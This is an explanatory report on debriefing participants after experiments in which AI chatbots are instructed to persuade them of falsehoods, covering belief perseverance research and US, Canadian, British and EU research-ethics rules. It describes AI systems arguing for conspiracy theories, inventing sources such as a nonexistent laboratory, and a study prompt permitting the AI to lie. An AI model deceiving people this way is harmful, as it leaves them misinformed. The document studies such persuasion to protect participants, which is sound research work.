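# Debriefing and Belief Perseverance in Experiments with Deceptive AI Text

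## What must a debriefing undo?

To study how far an AI system can push someone towards a false belief, researchers have to show participants deceptive AI text. This is AI-written text that a study uses to induce a false belief, either with false statements or with true ones that mislead. Afterwards, the researchers owe participants a debriefing, which is an account of the study's purpose, any deception it used and any false content it contained. Experiments since the 1970s have found that false beliefs can persist after a debriefing. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, meaning that a person keeps believing something after the original evidence for it has been discredited.

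In an invented example, Dana signs up for an online study advertised as research on how people talk to AI about everyday science. She is asked to rate the false claim that food from a microwave oven stays slightly radioactive, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and she gives it 30. She then chats for six minutes with an AI that the researchers have told to argue for the claim. The AI cites a Swiss laboratory that does not exist, correctly warns her about putting metal in the oven, and answers each of her doubts. Afterward, she rates the claim 65. She then reads on a closing screen that the study was about persuasion, that the AI had instructions to mislead her, and that some of what it wrote was false. Her final rating is 40, which is still 10 points higher than her first.

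In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it, and discussed it with a language model that argued for or against it. Participants whose AI had argued for the theory were then debriefed. They read a notice that the AI may have used fabricated information, then had a second conversation in which a fresh model, given the full transcript, rebutted each false claim. One participant's belief that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first chat, then fell to 10 after the debriefing. The average changes were far smaller. In the first of the four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points, and the debriefing then lowered it by 19.2, to a little under 6 points below its starting level.

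Dana's final rating is 10 points above her initial rating, and the chemtrails participant's is 39 points below theirs. Whether either debriefing worked depends on what it had to undo and on the right baseline for the final rating.

### Deception about the study, deception about the world

The study misled Dana about itself, since she thought it concerned everyday science. It also misled her about microwave ovens, and she can keep that false belief after the study ends. *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which the council of the American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted in April 2020, distinguishes four forms of deception. Three concern the study: who the researchers are, what they are doing or what situation the participant faces, and why they are doing it. The fourth is misinformation, or false information about the state of the world. A chatbot posing as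 a human counts as deception about the study, because it misrepresents the participant's situation. APSA also counts literally true information as deception if researchers intend it to mislead.

Either deception can occur without the other. Barnfield (2022), in *Misinformation in Experimental Political Science*, notes that a researcher can give people a false fact while being fully open about who is running the study and why. Costello and colleagues came fairly close to this: participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. The first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) may have gone further. In their prompt, the researchers permitted the AI to lie to persuade people of a given answer, and told it that each participant had signed a waiver acknowledging possible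 deception and would learn the correct answer afterwards. The prompt is evidence only of what the researchers told the AI, however. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, imagines the opposite case, in which someone believes a study is measuring cognitive ability when it is really measuring dishonest behaviour. That person has a grievance but may leave with no false belief about the world outside the laboratory.

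Disclosing the deception about the study does not by itself correct the false claim. From the notice on her screen, Dana learns that the AI was instructed to mislead. This should lower the weight she puts on its statements, but she still does not know whether her lunch is radioactive, because an AI instructed to mislead can also write much that is true. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, where the model was allowed to invent evidence, an automated fact-check rated about 27% of its pro-conspiracy claims as plainly false. Each conversation contained roughly 13 checkable claims, so a participant who learned only that "some" of the material was false would have had to guess which three or four to reject.

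Barnfield adds a further difficulty. Suppose researchers show voters an invented poll with one candidate far ahead. Some voters will try to make sense of the lead by thinking of reasons to like the candidate, and those reasons may then persuade them. The debriefing withdraws the poll. It cannot withdraw arguments that the voters supplied themselves and that the researchers never heard. (The psychology of such leftovers is a subject of its own.)

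*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 896 people in the United States. The experiment compared no debriefing with a standard debriefing, which is a general notice that some material was false or that the study involved deception, and with a specific debriefing, which names each false claim and explains why it is false. Both kinds of debriefing left participants feeling less manipulated and rating the study as more transparent, but only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in the false news. Researchers who judge a debriefing by how participants feel about it may therefore overlook people who are satisfied with the explanation but still believe the story.

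### The functions of debriefing

*Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022), following a 1977 paper by Tesch, gives debriefing at least three functions. The ethical function is to undo harm that taking part may have caused, whether through deception, an induced bad mood or false information. The educational function is to teach participants about research, which matters most when they are psychology students. The methodological function is to let researchers find out whether participants engaged with the experiment as the design assumed, and whether the debriefing itself worked, which Dana's third rating is meant to check.

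Researchers often treat the methodological function as the least important, and their publications reflect this. Greene and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2016 to 2021 that had exposed people to real-world misinformation. About 27% reported any debriefing, and only one paper reported measuring whether it had been effective. These low numbers are partly due to poor reporting. Among the minority of authors who answered a follow-up survey, 73% had debriefed their participants, though only 38% of their papers mentioned it. Still, only 4% had checked whether the debriefing worked.

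The part of debriefing's ethical function that deals with deception is called dehoaxing. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, guidance from William & Mary, an American university, defines it as clarifying the deception with participants and making sure they don't leave the study with false beliefs. The second task is much harder than the first. A researcher can clarify the deception by writing a paragraph, but reading it may not correct what participants believe. Greene and colleagues report Tesch's early observation that dehoaxing by debriefing assumes a kind of "magical undoing", as though being told that a statement was false returned people to the state they were in before they encountered it.

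A debriefing cannot undo everything that deception does to participants. Um quotes a list that gives debriefing several purposes beyond dehoaxing: relieving distress, justifying the deception to participants, and letting them withdraw their data. Um objects that none of this restores the chance to refuse, since someone who withdraws their data has still taken part in a study they might have declined had they understood it. The objection seems right, and it would hold even if every participant left with accurate beliefs. But it bears on whether researchers may deceive people in the first place, which is a matter for ethics boards (the committees that review research on people). At most, a debriefing can undo the changes that exposure made in what participants think and are inclined to do.

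### Belief, memory, trust and intention

Those changes are of several kinds, and they need not occur together. Belief is how true Dana now thinks the claim is. Memory is what she can recall, such as the Swiss laboratory. Trust in the source is how much she would rely on this AI, or another one, next time. Intended behaviour is what she plans to do, for instance whether to keep using the microwave at work.

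Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, found that debriefing can undo a false belief but leave some of the false memory. They filmed 20 people copying simple actions such as saluting or rubbing a table. Two days later they showed each person footage doctored to include two actions the person had never performed, and about four hours after that they explained which clips were fake. Participants rated belief and memory on eight-point scales. After the explanation, belief in the fake actions dropped from 5.93 to 2.63, no higher than belief in actions that nobody had performed or suggested (2.83). Memory for the fake actions dropped only to 3.73, compared with 2.55 for the never-suggested ones. Participants could still remember performing an action while accepting that they had not, which is called a non-believed memory. Greene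 and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, give the example of adults who remember Santa Claus coming down the chimney.

It is less clear how much a leftover memory matters. Greene and Murphy expect non-believed memories to influence behaviour less, since people don't leave out cookies for a Santa they don't believe in. They also note that in their earlier study of invented COVID-19 stories, effects on intentions were stronger among people who formed a false memory of the events. No debriefing should try to remove a memory of the conversation itself. If Dana remembers that an AI once tried to convince her of something untrue about microwaves, that memory is accurate and possibly useful.

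Surprisingly, participants may trust AI more after it has misled them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it had argued against one. The researchers measured trust before the debriefing, and the rating they report from afterward is of belief in the theory. A participant might well have given up the theory but kept the extra trust in chatbots. Debriefing could also reduce trust in researchers. Barnfield observes that many participants would never notice the deception unless the debriefing pointed it out, so disclosing it could make them warier of the next study.

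Finally, people's beliefs are not a reliable guide to what they intend to do. One of Greene and Murphy's invented stories, about privacy problems with a contact-tracing app, lowered people's intention to download the app by about 5%. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than 20 points. The share of participants willing to post in support of the theory rose by fewer than 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. Even if Dana's rating returned to 30, she might still heat her soup on the stove for a month.

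### Compared with what?

The study's effect on Dana is the gap between her final rating of 40 and the rating she would have given at the same moment if she had never seen the AI's false claims. This may differ from the 10-point rise from her starting rating of 30. If a news report that morning had already shaken her confidence in microwave ovens, the researchers are not responsible for that part of the rise. The effect can also be larger than the rise. Perhaps she would have looked the question up and settled on 10 if the chat had not persuaded her that she already knew the answer. Then even a return to 30 would leave her worse informed than she would have been without the study.

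Nobody can observe what Dana would have believed without the exposure, but researchers can estimate this for a group by using a never-exposed control, a randomly assigned group that does not see the false content. Because assignment is random, the control group's final ratings estimate what the exposed group would have believed without the exposure. The residual effect is the difference in belief between people who were exposed and then debriefed and people in the never-exposed control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both groups start at 30 on average and the debriefed group finishes at 40. If the never-exposed group rises to 37 because being asked twice about radioactive food makes people wonder, the residual effect is 3 points. If the never-exposed group instead falls to 24 after thinking the question over, the residual effect is 16 points. Comparing the debriefed group with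 its own baseline would give 10 points in both cases.

Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, compared participants' beliefs with those of a placebo group that saw harmless content. People who had just seen misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines had vaccine hesitancy 14.3 percentage points higher than the placebo group. Among people who had seen the misinformation and then received a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, a residual effect. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that this debriefing helped.

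The figures from Clark and colleagues show, on a small scale, how far a baseline rating can mislead. Belief in the never-suggested actions rose from 2.20 to 2.83 between the two sessions, although no one had tried to change it. Belief in the fake actions after debriefing was 2.63, which suggests a little leftover false belief when compared with the earlier figure but none when compared with the later one. With 20 participants, this is only an illustration. The same people also rated every action, so the never-suggested actions are only a rough substitute for a separate control group.

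The baseline works well in some settings. Costello and colleagues left out a group with no persuasive conversation because similar earlier work had found essentially no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories, found a similar pattern. Of the 197 control participants who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 3 ended below it, compared with 75 of 324 who had the full debunking conversation. This is reassuring for a single sitting, but less so for the people Costello and colleagues recruited, who had to be undecided (between 25 and 75 on the scale) and may drift more easily than believers do. It also doesn't show that beliefs would stay stable until a follow-up weeks later.

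A never-exposed control also lets researchers test a debriefing without withholding it from anyone. Withholding it from some participants would show whether it had any effect, but Greene and Murphy were reluctant to do that in mid-2020, because a pandemic was under way and their invented stories touched on vaccines. They showed each participant a random two of four fake stories, debriefed everyone, and a week later compared responses to the stories people had seen with responses to the ones they had not.

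Greene and Murphy describe the researcher's duty as leaving participants "as we found them", which suggests a residual effect of zero. Few people would object if a debriefing left participants better informed by making them believe a false claim less than if they had never taken part, as appears to have happened with the conspiracy theories. Lowering belief in true claims is less welcome. In the experiment with 896 participants, the standard debriefing slightly lowered belief in true news stories but did not lower belief in false ones. Dana, who knows only that some of what she read was false, might discard the true warning about metal in the oven as easily as a false claim.

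## What do ethics boards require of studies that mislead people?

Greene and Murphy's aim of leaving participants as the researchers found them is more demanding than ethics boards' rules. U.S. federal rules sometimes require researchers to give participants more information after misleading them, but don't require anyone to check whether the participants believe it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code and Canada's national policy are stricter in places, though neither requires this check.

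### Who has to follow the Common Rule

US ethics boards work mainly from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments share. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), part of the government's continuously updated online regulations, gives the text as of June 2026. The rule covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. An institution that does such research must promise the government in writing to comply. An ethics board must also approve the study unless it is exempt. The board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other tie to the institution.

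Whether the Common Rule covers an AI company's persuasion experiment depends on federal involvement. Such an experiment easily meets the rule's definition of research, which includes testing and evaluation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. But the rule does not apply if the company pays for the experiment itself and no federal agency regulates it. It does apply if the company takes a federal grant for the work, or joins a university in a federally supported project, where each institution is responsible for protecting participants. State and local laws can impose other duties, and a company outside the rule may still choose to submit its study to an ethics board.

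### Authorised deception

Many studies covered by the rule are exempt from most of its requirements. One exemption, at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions" in which adults agree in advance to take part and researchers collect only their spoken or written responses, or recordings of them. The procedure must be brief, harmless, painless, physically non-invasive and unlikely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact", and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Researchers must also meet privacy conditions, which they can do by recording the answers so that nobody can readily identify who gave them. A study in which people chat with an AI and then rate a claim can qualify, and the conspiracy-chatbot experiments by Costello and colleagues had exempt status.

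If the study deceives participants about its "nature or purposes", it loses the exemption unless they authorise the deception by agreeing to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes. They need not learn what the deception is. The term "authorised deception" comes from the preamble to the 2017 revision of the rule, quoted in guidance from SMWC, a college in Indiana. Brigham Young University's guidance, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, treats deception studies as generally ineligible for exemption unless participants learn in advance that deception will occur.

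Exempt studies are also free of the rule's provision on informing participants afterwards. An advisory committee wrote only that researchers "should consider debriefing after the intervention, as appropriate", in recommendations published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017). Under the Common Rule, researchers can therefore mislead adults who have authorised the deception and never tell them how they were misled. One defence of this arrangement is that the exemption covers only harmless procedures without serious lasting effects, so there should be little to correct. This defence is weaker for deceptive AI text, because it is uncertain whether the effects last.

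The condition on deception is also narrow. It concerns the nature and purposes of the research, so it covers deception about the study more clearly than deception about the world. The committee seems to have read it narrowly in one worked example, in which students browse a website and then try to solve a word puzzle that, unknown to them, has no solution. The committee judged the study exempt, assuming that the students had agreed to take part and the data were anonymous. Its analysis did not discuss the impossible puzzle as a deception or mention debriefing.

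A study can be ineligible even if participants authorise the deception. In another HHS example, a member of the research team poses as a match on a simulated dating app and rejects the students using it. The students know in advance that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods. The committee still found the study ineligible because the rejection and the debriefing could leave many of them ashamed or humiliated.

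The committee interprets "brief" to mean that the intervention should take between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day, though data collection may go on for longer. Researchers could therefore ask participants about their beliefs a month after a single chat with an AI without losing the exemption. A study in which a chatbot tried to change people's opinions every evening for eight weeks would not qualify, even if its messages were mild.

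### Changing what participants consent to

When a study is not exempt, participants must normally learn its purposes, procedures and foreseeable risks before they agree to it. Under 46.116(f), a board can let researchers omit or alter this information if it finds and documents the following:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the change.
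- The change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive "additional pertinent information after participation".

A further condition applies to studies that use identifiable data. The last item in the list is the closest the Common Rule comes to requiring a debriefing, but boards can decide that no further information is appropriate. If they decide that some is, researchers comply by providing it, so a closing screen like Dana's would probably be enough even if nobody's belief changed.

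Altered consent must still give participants the information that a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to join. Plenty of reasonable people would want to know that an AI would try to convince them of something false, so a strict reading of this requirement would rule out many deceptive designs under altered consent. A board could avoid the problem by waiving the consent requirements altogether, which the rule permits on the same findings. It seems odd that waiving consent should be easier to justify than altering it.

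A board must also apply the general approval criteria in 46.111. The study must minimise risks by using sound procedures, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must select participants equitably, adequately protect their privacy where appropriate, and include additional safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as a research risk. It can therefore consider whether participants in a persuasion experiment will go home misinformed, but not whether propagandists might learn from the results.

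None of these criteria mentions false beliefs, but a board could still use them to protect participants from them. It can require changes before it approves a study, so it could insist on a specific debriefing by arguing that a standard one fails to minimise risk. The criteria also require, "when appropriate", monitoring the data to keep participants safe, and a belief rating taken after the debriefing could reasonably count as monitoring. If that rating showed that false beliefs had persisted, researchers might have to report it, since institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants. This gives researchers an incentive not to measure beliefs after the debriefing.

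### A health chatbot under the US rules

In a hypothetical protocol, a university team with a federal grant to study AI persuasion recruits 1,000 adults online. Each chats for eight minutes with an AI instructed to argue, falsely, that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The consent form describes a conversation with an AI about a health topic and warns that information in the study may be inaccurate, but it does not mention the AI's instructions. Afterwards, participants rate the claim and read a debriefing.

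The grant brings the study under the Common Rule. The study involves adults, a short conversation and typed answers, so it could be exempt if the intervention is benign. However, the consent form leads participants to think they are discussing health with an AI, when the AI is meant to persuade them of a falsehood. On the most natural reading, this misleads them about the nature of the research, so the exemption requires authorised deception.

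The warning that information "may be inaccurate" is not enough to authorise deception, because it does not tell participants whether the researchers are concealing the study's purpose. Participants could easily read it as the usual disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes. The HHS advisory committee accepted fairly gentle wording in an example about restaurant tipping, where diners are told that the researchers will explain parts of the study only after it ends. A similar line would probably fix this form. But the team could then delete the warning about inaccurate information and still have authorised deception. Participants would have agreed to remain ignorant about the study without being told that they might leave with a false belief about their joints.

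The team could instead tell participants that it is testing whether an AI can persuade people of health claims, some of them false. It might then not be deceiving them about the nature or purposes of the research, so they might not need to authorise any such deception, even though the claim about knuckles would still be false. Telling participants this could change the results, but that is a separate problem.

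Whether the study poses minimal risk depends heavily on the claim. Minimal risk means the likelihood and size of anticipated harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A false belief about knuckles seems to meet this standard, since people hear such claims from relatives and the worst likely result is some needless worry. Greene and colleagues caution against overstating the danger of misinformation studies, because people often see misleading content in the media without accepting it, and the link between a single exposure and behaviour is unclear.

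Now suppose the protocol is the same except that the AI argues that people whose blood pressure has returned to normal can safely stop taking their tablets. Some of the 1,000 adults probably take such tablets, and they could have a stroke if they believed the AI and stopped. A board should not call that minimal risk. Although bad medical advice is common online, the comparison with daily life covers the probability of harm as well as its size, and the researchers have designed this conversation to be convincing. Excluding people who take the tablets would help, but it would not protect a relative who hears the claim from a participant. Without a finding of minimal risk, the board cannot alter or waive consent under 46.116(f), so the researchers would have to explain the study's purpose at the start.

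A good debriefing could lower the risk in either version by shortening the time that participants hold the false belief. If it brings belief down to the level of a control group that was never exposed, and belief stays there, the danger may last only minutes. If it leaves a residual effect, as the standard debriefing did in the COVID-19 vaccine experiment by Clayton and colleagues, some participants go home still holding the false belief. A board that approves the study because "participants will be debriefed" is assuming that the debriefing will correct the belief, and the Common Rule does not require researchers to provide evidence that it will.

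### What psychologists owe participants

The American Psychological Association (APA), not to be confused with the political scientists' APSA, has an ethics code that applies to its members regardless of who funds their research. The code could bind a psychologist at an AI company whose privately funded study falls outside the Common Rule, but it would not bind the engineers on the same project.

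Standard 8.07 of the code, in force since January 2017, permits deception only if the study's prospective value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

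Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and to take "reasonable steps" to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that their procedures have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

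This standard goes further than the Common Rule because it requires psychologists to correct false beliefs as well as disclose information, though only the misconceptions they are aware of. Greene and colleagues leave out that qualification when they quote the standard, but it is important for deceptive AI text. Researchers who write a fake news story know every false statement in it, but those who instruct an AI to argue for a falsehood may know only the main claim unless they examine the transcripts. The AI may, for example, have told one participant about a laboratory that doesn't exist. Similarly, researchers who don't measure belief after the debriefing may not know that a misconception remains.

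The December 2024 draft revision of APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would have psychologists "correct any misconceptions participants express about the research". For experiments that induce false beliefs, this looks weaker than the current wording. It drops the phrase "reasonable steps", which makes the duty sound stricter, but it covers only misconceptions that participants express and that concern the research. Dana's belief about microwave ovens is about the world, and she might never mention it unless someone asked.

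The draft also defines "reasonable" as the prevailing professional judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known at the time. The standard therefore depends partly on common practice. If few researchers test their debriefings, a psychologist can argue that skipping the test was reasonable. But the words "should have known" support the opposite argument, since decades of published research show that people can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited.

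The APA draft would also require psychologists whose research is independent of an institution or funding agency to follow standards comparable to those of federal or board-approved studies, which would partly close the gap for psychologists at private companies. Another provision would make psychologists responsible for the scientific accuracy of any AI-created materials they use. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with experiments that use AI to create inaccurate material on purpose, and the draft's standards on deception and debriefing do not mention AI. Public comment on the draft closed in March 2025. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when a task force planned to discuss the current draft at the association's convention, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

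### Canada and Britain

The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022) is more explicit about debriefing, but its conditions for altered consent resemble the American ones. They include minimal risk and a requirement to show that the research would otherwise be impossible or impracticable. Researchers must define exactly what they want to alter, and they must use a design with fuller disclosure if it would achieve the study's aims. The policy also recognises a wider range of deceptions than the US exemption does, because its examples include false information about events and social conditions as well as about the study's purpose.

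When a study alters consent, researchers must debrief participants and let them withdraw their data whenever this is "possible, practicable and appropriate". The debriefing should therefore happen before researchers merge the data or remove identifying details. Boards should weigh the risks and benefits of the debriefing itself, and they must consider the plan for debriefing, or the justification for omitting it, together with the alteration to consent. This could prompt a board to look closely at the debriefing before it approves the deception.

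But the correction the policy requires is mostly an explanation of the study. Researchers must tell participants why they misled them and why the research is important. "To address any misconceptions that may have arisen", they must also explain why the procedures were necessary for valid findings. That would help someone who misunderstood the experiment, but it would not tell Dana whether her lunch is radioactive.

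The British Psychological Society's code of human research ethics treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to respond with discomfort, anger or objections when they learn of it. This standard depends on how participants feel about the deception, so a study could meet it even if they were content but still misinformed. The code's guidance on debriefing is closer to a standard based on results, because it warns that describing the study may not be enough to remove harmful after-effects. For example, researchers who have put someone in a bad mood should restore a good one before the person leaves. The same reasoning would support correcting a false belief until it is gone, although the code does not require researchers to measure whether the belief remains.

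### Does the EU's ban on manipulative AI apply?

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A chatbot built to deceive people falls under this ban only if it meets further conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

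A changed belief is not enough to meet those conditions. The knuckle-cracking chatbot falls well short of them because no significant harm is expected. The blood-pressure chatbot is more likely to meet them because stopping medication can injure people.

The Act has two research exclusions that might cover even that study. The first is for AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A chatbot built for one experiment would probably qualify, while a commercial assistant running on a researcher's prompt is less likely to, because its developer did not make it solely for research. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It would therefore be harder to apply to a field experiment, such as the one that placed AI-written comments on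 Reddit, than to a study on a survey page. Neither exclusion mentions debriefing, so researchers who qualify must still consult their ethics board and professional code about that duty.

### What researchers report and what they do

Because the rules are so loose, the quality of debriefing depends largely on researchers' habits. In the review by Greene and colleagues, only three of the 346 papers, under 1%, reported warning participants that they might see misinformation. This did not surprise the reviewers, since such studies often need some deception. They were more surprised by the 27% rate for debriefing.

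Discipline explains part of the pattern. About a quarter of the papers were in psychology, and 41% of those reported a debriefing. The review's counts imply a rate of about 23% for the rest. What counts as a misinformation study also matters. Roughly 40% of the papers were survey-style studies, in which participants might rate a list of myths about COVID-19. Emails to the reviewers suggest that many researchers who ran these surveys did not think they were exposing anyone to misinformation. Greene and colleagues disagree, because a false claim in a survey from a reputable university can gain credibility if nobody retracts it.

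Published papers understate how often researchers debrief, but the 73% rate in the follow-up survey probably overstates it. The reviewers contacted 281 corresponding authors, and 87 replied, covering 97 papers. Psychologists were more likely to reply, and the papers covered had reported debriefing more often than the full set had. Combining the survey answers with the published reports for the remaining papers gives a minimum of roughly 37%, though the survey answers are the researchers' own accounts.

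When researchers debriefed participants without reporting it in their papers, they usually gave a general debriefing rather than a specific one. Specific debriefings appeared in 33% of the respondents' papers and 42% of their survey answers, while general debriefings appeared in 2% and 29%. The experiment with 896 participants found that a general debriefing did not significantly reduce belief in false news. So although more researchers debriefed participants than their papers suggest, this offers much less reassurance about what those participants went on to believe.

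Greene and colleagues make ten recommendations that go considerably beyond the rules. Researchers should first consider whether they need real-world misinformation and whether a low-risk topic would work. In the debriefing, they should list every false item the participant saw and, if possible, explain why it is false. They should leave out items the participant did not see, since these can cause confusion and distrust. This is easy enough with four fixed news stories, but when an AI has a different conversation with each participant, researchers would have to prepare a separate debriefing from each transcript.

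The debriefing also has to reach everyone who saw the false content, including those who leave early. The review suggests a prominent exit button that leads to the full debriefing, or a link sent to every participant through the recruitment platform. It rejects several common reasons for omitting a debriefing, such as the fear that it will upset participants or that they will tell others about the experiment.

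Murphy and Greene (2023), in *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, call effective debriefing an "essential requirement". The 2022 recommendations suggest checking whether a debriefing was effective by testing participants' understanding, for instance with a multiple-choice question. This would catch people who skipped the text, and it is more than any of the rules or codes require. But participants can understand a correction without believing it. For example, Dana could correctly select "the researchers say this claim is false" and still rate the claim 40.

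## Why do false beliefs survive being retracted?

People can understand and accept a debriefing and still keep the belief it was meant to remove. The classic evidence comes from two experiments in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which tested 204 female students, 60 in high school and the rest at university.

### Random scores on a test of suicide notes

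Participants read 25 pairs of suicide notes. The experimenter told them that one note in each pair was real and the other fake, and that telling them apart was a test of social sensitivity and empathy. After each choice, participants were told whether they had picked correctly, but the experimenters had fixed the results in advance, randomly assigning each participant a score of 24 out of 25, an average score of 17, or a poor score of 10.

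One group of participants answered questions about their ability without any debriefing. A second group first received an outcome debriefing, a standard form of debriefing in which the experimenter explained that the score was false and had been assigned at random. A third group first received a process debriefing, which also explained how beliefs can outlast their evidence, to help participants resist this. For example, someone who hears that she is good at the task may remember times when she sensed that a friend was unhappy. Those memories may still seem like evidence of her talent after she learns that the score was false.

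Participants rated their own ability and predicted how well they would do on more pairs of notes. After an outcome debriefing, the group given the high score still had the highest expectations, followed by the average-score group and then the low-score group. The experimenters had assigned the scores at random, so the scores gave participants no reason to differ in their expectations, and the three groups should have been about equally good at the task. This let Ross and colleagues detect the error without knowing how good anyone was.

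The process debriefing did better, and Ross and colleagues found that it was generally enough to eliminate participants' false impressions of themselves.

In the second experiment, other students watched participants receive their scores and then their debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, these observers also kept their impressions of the participants' ability. The theory that people hold on to a belief because they want it to be true doesn't easily explain this, since an observer has little reason to care whether a stranger can spot a fake note. It also doesn't easily explain why participants who had received low scores went on thinking they were bad at the task, when they could have felt better at once by accepting that the scores were false.

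Motivation may still have some effect. Miketta's doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018), describes later research by Guenther and Alicke in which recipients and observers held on to retracted praise equally, but recipients held on to retracted criticism less than observers did. So people seem to resist unflattering feedback about themselves somewhat, but not enough to eliminate its effect.

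### Explanations that outlive the evidence

Most researchers Miketta reviews prefer a cognitive explanation. When people learn something surprising, they look for reasons it might be true, and a later retraction doesn't remove those reasons. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested this idea with invented evidence about firefighters.

In their first experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates each read about two trainee firefighters, one who later succeeded and one who failed. They also read the trainees' supposed answers to questions that offered a risky and a cautious option. The successful trainee was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the rest. Each student described the relationship between risk-taking and success, then wrote a page explaining it.

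Two thirds of these students then read a debriefing, which explained that the researchers had invented information to suggest one relationship or the other, had assigned students to a version at random, and did not know the true relationship. Another 10 students, the control group, never learned which firefighter had succeeded. All 70 then gave their own views anonymously. On one measure, they estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers to five new questions would be risky. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, so a positive number means the students associated risk-taking with success.

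| Condition | Risk-taker succeeded | Cautious one succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explanation, no debriefing | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1: explanation, then debriefing | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 1: control group | 19.4 | 19.4 | none |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
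| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

In the first experiment, about 70% of the gap remained after the debriefing. When the researchers combined this measure with two others, they could not rule out chance as the reason the gap had narrowed. Compared with the control group, debriefed students were 12.3 points too favourable to risk-taking if they had read about a successful risk-taker, and 24.9 points too unfavourable if they had read about a successful cautious firefighter. These differences are close to the residual effect described in the first section, but the comparison was not strictly randomised because the control group took part in separate sessions.

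The second experiment varied whether students wrote an explanation. This time, students learned in the debriefing that everything about the two firefighters was invented. About 84% of the original gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 45% among those who had not. Writing an explanation therefore increased perseverance, but beliefs could persevere without it. The students who wrote nothing may have explained the relationship to themselves.

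The design leaves some doubt about how the explanations did this. No group in the second experiment wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so writing may have strengthened the belief initially rather than protected it from the retraction. The difference matters little to a researcher who has to correct the belief, since the debriefing has more to undo either way.

In the first experiment, beliefs persisted more among students who gave a general reason why one trainee succeeded than among those who merely pointed out that he had chosen more, or fewer, of the risky options. One general reason was that a firefighter must brave danger to save people from a burning building; another was that a reckless firefighter will get himself and others killed. The difference makes sense, because only a general reason still applies after the two trainees turn out to be fictional. In the second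 experiment, the correlation was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Anderson and colleagues also interviewed the students afterwards. All of them could describe the debriefing accurately, and none suspected that it was false. They thought that the relationship they had studied was the correct one and that the two invented firefighter cases had little bearing on that. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker worried on the researchers' behalf that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

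Researchers still disagree about why explaining an outcome helps belief in it persist. Miketta cites an experiment by Davies in which people who thought up their own explanations for an outcome held on to their belief in it more than people who read other people's explanations, even highly convincing ones. In an experiment by Fleming and Arrowood, participants who counted backwards from 200 in threes between the feedback and the retraction showed less perseverance, perhaps because they had less opportunity to think up reasons. But Carroll found that merely imagining an outcome had as strong an effect as explaining it, which suggests that an outcome may seem more likely just because it comes to mind easily.

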